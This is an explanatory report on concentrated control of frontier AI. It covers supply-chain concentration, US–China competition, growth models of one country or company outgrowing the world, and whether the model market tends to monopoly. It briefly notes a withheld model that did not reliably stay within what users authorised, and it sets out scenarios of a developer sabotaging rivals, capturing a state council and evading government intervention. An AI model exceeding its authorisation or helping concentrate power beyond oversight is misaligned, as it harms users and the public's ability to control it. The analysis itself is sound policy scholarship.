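# Concentrated control of frontier AI: effects on competition and institutional change

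## What it means for AI capability to be concentrated

Artificial intelligence (AI) capability is concentrated when one company or one country holds a large share of what the most advanced AI systems can do. In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest systems, and a larger group of Chinese companies is some months behind. Researchers ask what would happen to markets, rival states and political institutions if one developer or one state held most of that capability. They disagree about whether the others would catch up, whether governments would still need the people they govern, and whether one careful developer would be safer than several hurried ones.

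### Frontier models and what goes into them

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. By this definition, a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary product in 2026. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, so they have based it on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York.

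A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To find good values for them, a developer needs compute, data, researchers and the capital to pay for all three.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and those chips depend on a long chain of suppliers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration across the links in this chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities also use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. One firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms (or, for a mineral, countries) that would produce the same figure. US agencies treat a market as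 highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Link in the chain | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms, which rent out data centres | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1.0 |
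| Gallium, a metal used in electronics | about 9,800 | 1.0 |

By these numbers, models are the least concentrated part of the AI business, and Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the wrong part. That conclusion is slightly overstated, because the figure for models measures usage, which is a poor guide to capability. A dozen providers can share the traffic while three of them own all the strongest models. But the upstream parts of the supply chain are as concentrated as the numbers suggest, since everyone depends on the one company that makes the lithography machines.

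Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, mostly from the public internet (pre-training), and then on tasks and examples made for the purpose (post-training). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that Chinese and American developers largely pre-train on the same internet, so pre-training text gives nobody much of an edge. Post-training data might provide one. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for post-training data is still young.

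Researchers are scarce and go where the chips and the money are. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

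### Who is at the front

The firm Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines the results into one score. Its ranking of 17 November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also train their own models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Fable had 65 points in late November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A recent change in the tests accounts for a little of that gap.

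Public rankings leave out systems that the public cannot use, but this report counts them as part of frontier AI capability. The leading developers have such systems. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It sells Fable, which has strong safeguards, to anyone who pays, and Mythos to organisations that apply for it and pass a check. OpenAI finished a model called GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

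None of these systems is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the work people do. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that top its capabilities index. Several arguments about concentration concern AI that could replace most workers, and to that extent they are about future systems.

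The United States and China lead frontier AI, but their industries are concentrated to different degrees. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes an American frontier of three companies and a Chinese field of dozens, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even Meituan, a food delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Most of the Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

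### Developers, states, and control of one by the other

Concentration here means the largest holder's share of frontier capability or of an input to it. The holder may be a developer or a state, and people who warn of "concentration" often do not say which. A state does not automatically control the developers on its soil. Concentration among developers, concentration among states, and state control of developers can therefore change independently of one another.

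A leading AI developer can fall behind without its country falling behind. In November 2026 the top place on the Artificial Analysis index passed from Google to Anthropic within a week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google lost the lead, but it stayed in the United States. Similarly, Gul argues that China has so many capable companies that one or two could fail badly and the country would still be near the frontier.

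Concentration among countries can also change on its own. In the autumn, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on data centres renting computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, delayed releases as a result. If the rules hold back Chinese developers as a whole, the American share of frontier capability rises while the balance between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stays the same.

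State control depends on who decides what a developer builds and who may use it. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The announcement brought senior officials closer to the industry, but it did not give them command of the companies or move any capability from one company or country to another. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of struggles to come. A government that fully controlled its developers would not have had such a dispute.

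A developer can also come to control the state that formally controls it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a hypothetical scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under one council. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Some years later, the company's executives are steering the council.

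### Why a model is easy to copy and a chip is not

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a theorem. They call it excludable if its holder can keep others from using it.

A trained model is non-rival because it is a file that many parties can hold and use at once. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk. Training may be very expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing. The holder can exclude others only by keeping the weights secret, so it runs the model in its own data centres and sells the answers. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. Even without the weights, a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up the ability to exclude others,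 because it cannot recall the copies.

Chips are both rival and excludable. A processor working on one company's problem cannot work on another's at the same time, and its owner can deny others access to it. Making a second chip takes the same machines, memory and packaging as making the first. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that these properties make compute unusually easy to govern, because authorities can detect it, count it and withhold it. A copied model still needs chips to run, so someone who steals a frontier model gains its capabilities but can use them only on the scale their own hardware allows.

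Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others through trade, imitation, publication or theft, and AI models diffuse easily. Where diffusion is slow, the holder can collect rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. If a developer would stay in business on $10 billion a year but earns $15 billion because of its lead, the extra $5 billion is rent. A developer has durable dominance if rivals cannot close its lead for years, even when they try, so a week at the top of a ranking does not qualify.

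Institutional change means a lasting change in the rules that allocate power and property, such as a new constitution, a wider right to vote, or a regulator with real powers. A dominant developer or state may want to prevent such changes, or may impose them itself.

### Four views of where concentration leads

The best-known version of the view that a lead in AI compounds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that the first project to build a superintelligent system might obtain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. According to 80,000 Hours, a lead compounds once AI can do AI research, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A follower six months behind then faces a widening gap, because the leader makes more progress in each six months than in the last. Stead and Hobbs add that such a lead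 could last by weakening the challenges from rival firms and countries that have often brought down leaders.

Others think leads erode. 80,000 Hours itself gives reasons why they might: the feedback could fade, or progress could come to depend less on expensive pre-training and more on extra computation when models are used, which more companies could afford. Gul expects many Chinese companies to overtake the Americans in one area after another, but no single company to do so in every area. Qian disagrees about the general frontier and finds that China has stayed months behind on every broad measure. The record so far fits neither view neatly, since China has not caught up and the United States has not pulled away. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, almost two years after DeepSeek's first success, although China has roughly a sixteenth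 of the American computing power.

Another view, held by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, is that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market towards a few firms. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. To recover $10 billion, it needs $1,000 from each of ten million customers, but only $100 from each of a hundred million. Small developers have too few customers to recover that cost at competitive prices. But a few firms may still compete hard. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both priced their new flagship models a fifth below the ones they replaced. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers, so the number of firms does not establish how much power they have.

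A third worry is that AI could weaken governments' reasons to serve their citizens. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, such as oil income, rather than on taxing its people's work, so its rulers have less reason to keep those people healthy, educated and content. 80,000 Hours argues that many governments could end up in this position if AI companies supplied most of their revenue and machines did most of the work. They would then have no economic motive to serve citizens, though elections might continue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil states. Stead and Hobbs extend the point beyond taxes, since rulers have also needed people as soldiers, officials and police. The argument depends on AI replacing most workers.

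Finally, some people would welcome concentration if the right body held it. Developers in a race have a reason to skip safety checks, while a project with no close rival could take its time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for a project led by the US government, and Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international one in 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares part of this reasoning but does not call for a single project. He argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects central control altogether and describes it as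 a demand that returns with every major technology. Another objection is that a project strong enough to end the race might also be too strong for anyone to restrain.

These views part on a handful of questions:

- When one developer pulls ahead, how long do the others take to do the same, and is that time getting longer or shorter?
- What can a determined rival with plenty of money still not obtain?
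- Once AI does much of the research on AI, will a lead grow faster than rivals can copy it?
- If only a few firms can afford to build frontier models, will they go on competing?
- Can a government live on AI income as some governments live on oil?
- Would whoever controls the strongest AI want to block new rules, and be able to?
- Would a single project spend its lead on safety, and who could stop it if it did not?

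## The view that a lead grows into lasting dominance

In 2014, Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough that its holder could dominate the world, whether or not it chose to. This requires far more than lasting dominance of a market. A company that rivals cannot catch for five years dominates its market, but the police could still enter its data centres.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought, considers whether a country could dominate the world through economic growth rather than the more obvious route of military force. The country that leads in AI might grow so much faster than the others that it ends up producing more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he leaves out the possibility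 that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This omission matters only if the economic argument works, but it is a large one, because a country that expected to become irrelevant within a few years would have good reason to act while it could.

### Two feedback loops

A research loop forms when AI does the research that improves AI. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), because it depends on people. AI grows much faster: the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. If AI could do the researchers' work, research effort would grow as fast as AI does, and a developer could repeat the loop many times on the chips it already owned.

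A production loop forms when an economy can turn its output into more workers. Today a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than twice the output, because people have to run the machines. With AGI and capable robots, a factory could make the robots that build the next factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough estimate of the return on such a robot. Running almost without a break, it works about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so in a job that pays $50,000 it earns its owner $250,000 a year. At a price of $100,000 and running costs of $25,000 a year, it pays for itself in under six months, and an owner who spent all the earnings on more robots would double the stock in that time. The estimate assumes that the robot can do the job, but the same paper compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that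 of an extremely drunk person.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth very much. Forecasts listed in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, suggest that predicted growth depends heavily on how much human labour AI is assumed to replace. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9% to 1.6% in total over ten years. Robin Hanson, who modelled machines that can do every human task, got growth of about 45% a year. All the listed forecasts except Hanson's assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. Davidson's argument requires AI that can replace nearly all of it, including physical work.

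### Why accelerating growth widens a gap

Under exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If one starts with twice the output of the other and both grow by 3% a year, it still has twice the output a century later. Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises over time, and it does not preserve the ratio. Davidson models it with this equation:

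Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times the output at that moment, so the bigger country grows faster. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the gap develops like this:

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
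| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

By t = 49, the larger country's growth rate has risen from 2% to 100% per unit of time, and the smaller one's from 1% to about 2%. At t = 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so something, such as a shortage of energy or materials, must slow its growth before then. Davidson's conclusion therefore requires growth to become very fast before it meets a limit. He thinks output would have to double every couple of years, and that with the best possible technology it could double in weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complicated machinery can copy itself that quickly, though it notes that fruit flies face no regulatory hurdles such as planning permission.

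Under the same equation, a smaller country could overtake a larger one if its k were high enough. With k = 0.03, the smaller country in the table would initially grow at 3% against the larger one's 2%, draw level at t = 25 and then pull away. This could happen in practice because the feedback depends on how much of its output a country reinvests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian governments might grow faster than democracies because they can hold down consumption or ignore environmental rules.

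The same paper models two economies that follow the same path, E(t) = e^(tⁿ), and differ only in that one started earlier by an amount c. The ratio of the leader's economy to the other's is e^((t+c)ⁿ − tⁿ). If n = 1, growth is exponential and a head start of c = 1 gives a constant ratio of about 2.7. If n = 2, the growth rate itself rises, and the same head start gives a ratio of about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2.

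In this model the follower is always exactly one unit of time behind the leader. Because growth accelerates, the follower's share of their combined output shrinks towards zero, and it could hold its share only by shortening the lag. If growth levelled off instead, the follower would reach the same plateau one unit of time after the leader, and the gap in output would close.

### Trade, suppliers, imitation and precedent

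The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Davidson points out that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy of their combined size. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone's growth was accelerating, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Once it has that, it can refuse any trade that would help the others catch up and still outgrow them.

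Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the split would go from 25:75 to 200:75, which is 73%. China could also pass one half if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced systems required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc has an easier start than any single country. The British precedent also suggests that a lead may not last, since Britain lost its position once other countries had industrialised too.

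A leader also depends on foreign suppliers. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of the best chips. Davidson argues that the leader could withstand the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and would still outgrow the rest. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. If output doubled every year, the leader would soon recover from even a large loss.

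Davidson's example works because everyone loses the same proportion of their output. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 55 units and loses two thirds of them, while the others start with 45 and lose half. The leader then produces about 18 units and the others 22.5, so the leader has less than half of world output and the others can outgrow it. His reply therefore fails if the leader needs its suppliers much more than they need it.

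Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy a leader's technology. Invention is slow and expensive, and a country behind the frontier can skip much of it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. To keep its technology secret, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling it. Chips and robots are particularly hard to protect because a foreign buyer can take them apart.

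Davidson expects strong commercial pressure to share AI with other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI that can't do physical work is worth much more in combination with them. An American developer could sell a German manufacturer the expertise to build better robots in its existing factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. If several American developers competed for the contract, the German company might keep most of the gains. If only one developer had the technology, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains itself. In that case, concentration among developers would help the United States pull ahead, even if its government did nothing.

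Whether followers could keep up with an accelerating leader by copying depends on whether people or AI do the copying. If the leader's AI does research 100 times as fast as people do, foreign engineers who need a year to take apart and reproduce a new machine would finish with one that is a century out of date by the old pace of progress. But if followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or can rent the leader's, copying also speeds up, and copiers start with more clues than inventors do. Trade in machines would therefore do little for followers who lacked the AI to understand them.

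Finally, after a bloc outgrew everyone else, some of its members could do the same to the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises to one another. He puts more weight on two other answers. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from breaking away.

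After considering these objections, Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it. He is unsure whether the effort would succeed.

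### Making a temporary lead permanent

Growth on Earth must eventually level off, and followers could then catch up. Davidson thinks a leader might prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output when large-scale industry in space became possible might take 90% of the solar system's resources. The other countries could later match its technology, but together they would have only a ninth of its energy and materials.

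Expansion into space would preserve a lead without necessarily enlarging it. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources there, particularly if other countries saw what was at stake. It would get more if it arrived first and could keep the others out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think it could, which is that latecomers would have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity, while an industry already in space would not. The paper's historical example is Russia, which enlarged its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. That territory still supports Russia's power today.

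According to the same paper, a leader could do something similar on Earth by buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, building solar farms on the high seas or filing enormous numbers of patents. Most of these moves depend on other countries respecting the leader's claims. The paper therefore recommends clear international law on space, so that violations would be obvious and other governments would be more likely to intervene early.

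### Could a single company do it?

Davidson's essay ends with a scenario he considers plausible but unlikely, in which one company outgrows the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, improve its models rapidly, and use the investment this attracted to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could protect its position by lobbying or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, human or artificial, but still very little of the world's machinery.

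The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories, equipment and buildings. No company could buy more than half of that. Davidson instead supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can reproduce itself, and has nine months left before a competitor matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion by then, which is more than everyone else has.

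The scenario's plausibility depends largely on the doubling time, which Davidson estimated at about a year for the period just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need its monopoly for nearly nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. He therefore thought the scenario unlikely. In a later note, he said that AGI was the wrong starting point, because the company would begin its expansion only after its AI had finished improving its own software. By then the AI would be far more capable than AGI and might design machinery that reproduces much faster. He now finds the scenario more plausible, though the note gives no new doubling time.

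A company has an easier task than a country in one respect, because a single management can decline sales that would help its rivals, while a government would have to impose that restraint on thousands of firms. But a company is also subject to a government. Officials who watched it build more industrial capacity than their own country had would see a military threat, and the company would have to keep them from intervening for the whole period.

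### Are economies already diverging?

The Council of Economic Advisers named its paper after the "Great Divergence", the period in which industrialising countries left the rest of the world behind. The Council asks whether AI will cause another but does not reach a conclusion. The paper excludes AGI, so it cannot test Davidson's argument directly, but its figures show whether large differences in resources have so far produced large differences in capability.

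Countries differ greatly in the resources they devote to AI. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which came second. The Chinese state also spends heavily, by one estimate $56 billion in 2025. In May 2025, the United States had about 74% of the AI computing capacity recorded in a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world total. Yet the Council describes the gap between countries' best models as relatively small. It cites a November 2025 Microsoft report in which seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the last of the seven, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States.

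So an enormous advantage in money and chips had produced a lead of only months. This is evidence against the idea that leads in AI were already compounding, and the Council had no motive to understate the American lead, since its paper promotes a policy of "American AI dominance". But the small lead is weak evidence about the future, because in the models above the gap between leader and follower hardly changes until growth accelerates, and AI was doing little of the work in AI research in 2025.

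### How much AI speeds up AI research

That share rose sharply in 2026. In September Anthropic published an index that measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its model Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% and at AL5 on none. The company's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time.

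Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls Anthropic's index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index is good evidence that Claude does more of the work, but much weaker evidence about speed, because the work AI does not do can still hold up a project. Anthropic also compiled the index itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

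Anthropic had already run into this problem by June. Two press accounts of its report that month, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, give different figures for the share of code Claude writes, but both report that the bottleneck had moved to the people who check it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast.

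The report described three possible futures: the trend stalls, people keep directing increasingly productive AI, or AI takes over its own development entirely. Anthropic placed itself in the second, according to The Decoder, and thought a stall unlikely because it saw no sign of one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the research loop would have to be to accelerate by itself. It starts from a standard model of innovation in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on past discoveries. Those discoveries might make new ones easier to find, but in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

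Cunningham and colleagues then let AI do research alongside people. Better algorithms make a more capable model, which finds more improvements to the algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along the loop. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if:

(effect of existing algorithms on new improvements) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

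In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3, the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5 and the effect of capability on new improvements is 1.2. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If better AI raises the effect of capability on new improvements to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. The total can stay below 1 even when AI does all of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but this would not happen if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find.

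Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real models using Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, but the loop would need it to multiply by about 4 to sustain itself.

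They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find that the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Several things could prevent it. AI may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case people remain the bottleneck. Testing new ideas takes chips, so having many more ideas is of limited use to a developer that can test only a few. Past improvements in algorithms also came while developers were using more computation every year, and might not have happened without that growth.

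While the loop stays below the threshold, a developer cannot extend its lead through better AI alone. It has to keep adding chips, staff and money, and a rival with enough of these can keep up. Above the threshold, the developer's progress would keep accelerating with the resources it already has. Even then, a rival that can rent the leader's AI can use it for its own research, so the leader gains most from models that it keeps to itself or, like Anthropic's Mythos, sells only to approved customers.

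An acceleration in AI research might also be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy, and the first could improve much faster than the second. A developer might then have models that no rival could match at designing AI, but still be unable to run a factory with them. Davidson's argument about countries depends on the broad abilities as well, and on robots.

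## Whether the market for frontier models tends to monopoly

Even without an accelerating research loop, one developer could come to dominate AI if a single supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than two, as with railways in the nineteenth century. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain how this could happen in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They found the market fiercely competitive in November 2024 but doubted that it would stay that way.

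### Why one supplier can be cheapest

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training a model is a large one-time cost, and adapting it to a particular use, such as working with a hospital's records, is a smaller one. Running the model costs little per answer. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. A year later, OpenAI was charging $1 for 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) written by GPT-4o, probably close to the cost of producing them.

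Suppose, for example, that training a frontier model costs $1 billion, serving one customer for a year costs $20, and 100 million customers split equally among the suppliers.

| Suppliers | Customers each | Training cost per customer | Total cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $10 | $30 |
| 2 | 50 million | $20 | $40 |
| 4 | 25 million | $40 | $60 |
| 10 | 10 million | $100 | $120 |

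Serving the whole market costs $3 billion with one supplier and $4 billion with two. The extra $1 billion pays for a second model that does the same things as the first.

Now suppose there are two suppliers with identical models, each charging $40 and breaking even. If one cuts its price to $39, it wins all 100 million customers, its cost falls to $30 each, and it makes $900 million. The other has already spent $1 billion on training, so any price above $20 is better than having no customers, and it undercuts the first. The price falls towards $20, at which neither company recovers any of its training cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Eventually one company gives up, and the survivor can raise its price. The profits might attract a newcomer, but it would have to spend $1 billion on training and then face the same price war.

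Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to a price war, since prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Price competition is much milder when customers care which model they use. A programmer who prefers Claude won't switch to save a dollar, so Anthropic and its rivals can each charge more than their running costs.

A general-purpose model also has economies of scope. The same model can check code, edit an article and plan a holiday, so its developer spreads the training cost over more markets than a specialist could.

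The inputs are also scarce. Spending on computation for training frontier models had about tripled every year for 15 years. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, extends the trend to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra point out that this growth has to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the economy. Large technology companies also own data that others cannot get, such as Google's YouTube videos, and many news sites now block the programs that collect text for training. Researchers go where the chips are, so a new developer has to pay them extra to move.

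### The natural monopoly argument

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning appears to fit this definition, because training is expensive and each additional answer costs little. He and Ganesh Sitaraman have since proposed that governments act before a monopoly forms, for instance by regulating AI companies' prices, financing competitors or building a public alternative.

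Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the training cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, compared with expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. In their view, an entry cost of $1 billion does not keep competitors out of a market that large.

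AI may still meet the definition of a natural monopoly. If every supplier has to pay for its own training run, serving the market with two suppliers always costs one training run more than serving it with one, however big the market is. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, the total would be $6 billion with one firm and $7 billion with two. Their example is a factory that makes all the world's ping-pong balls until it reaches capacity, when a second firm can build the next factory as cheaply as the first could. Data centres also reach capacity, but a trained model does not, because its owner can copy it to any number of data centres.

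Their figures do suggest that duplication may be cheap enough for several firms to survive. If the example above had a billion customers instead of 100 million, one supplier would cost $21 per customer and two would cost $22, and most people would pay the extra dollar to have a choice.

But training costs have been growing too. If the market grows tenfold and a training run also becomes ten times as expensive, the costs go back to $30 and $40. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. The $1 billion also covers only a training run, not the experiments before it, the runs that failed or most of the staff. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier soon has to pay for all of these again. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of frontier developers mainly to research and growth, rather than to past investments failing to pay off. That is probably right, but a company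 has to keep spending on research if its rivals release a better model every few months.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a frontier model soon becomes much cheaper to reproduce. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model could be reproduced for $125 million after two years. They compare this to a railway whose construction costs halve every eight months, so that a rival could soon lay a parallel track for very little. Open-weight developers already offer models that would have been at the frontier some months earlier, so a leader can charge a monopoly price only for what those models cannot yet do.

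The value of having the most capable model depends on what customers use it for. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that people use models close to the frontier for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. One company could therefore have a monopoly on models for the hardest software work while dozens competed to supply models for translation.

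### How the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra's first concern is that the market could tip, meaning that one or a few firms end up with the customers and profits after a period of open competition. This happened with many online platforms. Competitors rushed in after a pioneer, and all of them lost money for years until most gave up. Each accepted the losses because it hoped to be the one that survived. Fierce competition and large losses today are therefore weak evidence against a monopoly later.

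The surviving platforms benefited from economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data, and habit. AI also has economies of scale, and they are growing faster than they did for platforms. But it mostly lacks network effects. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour joins, whereas social media are useless without other people.

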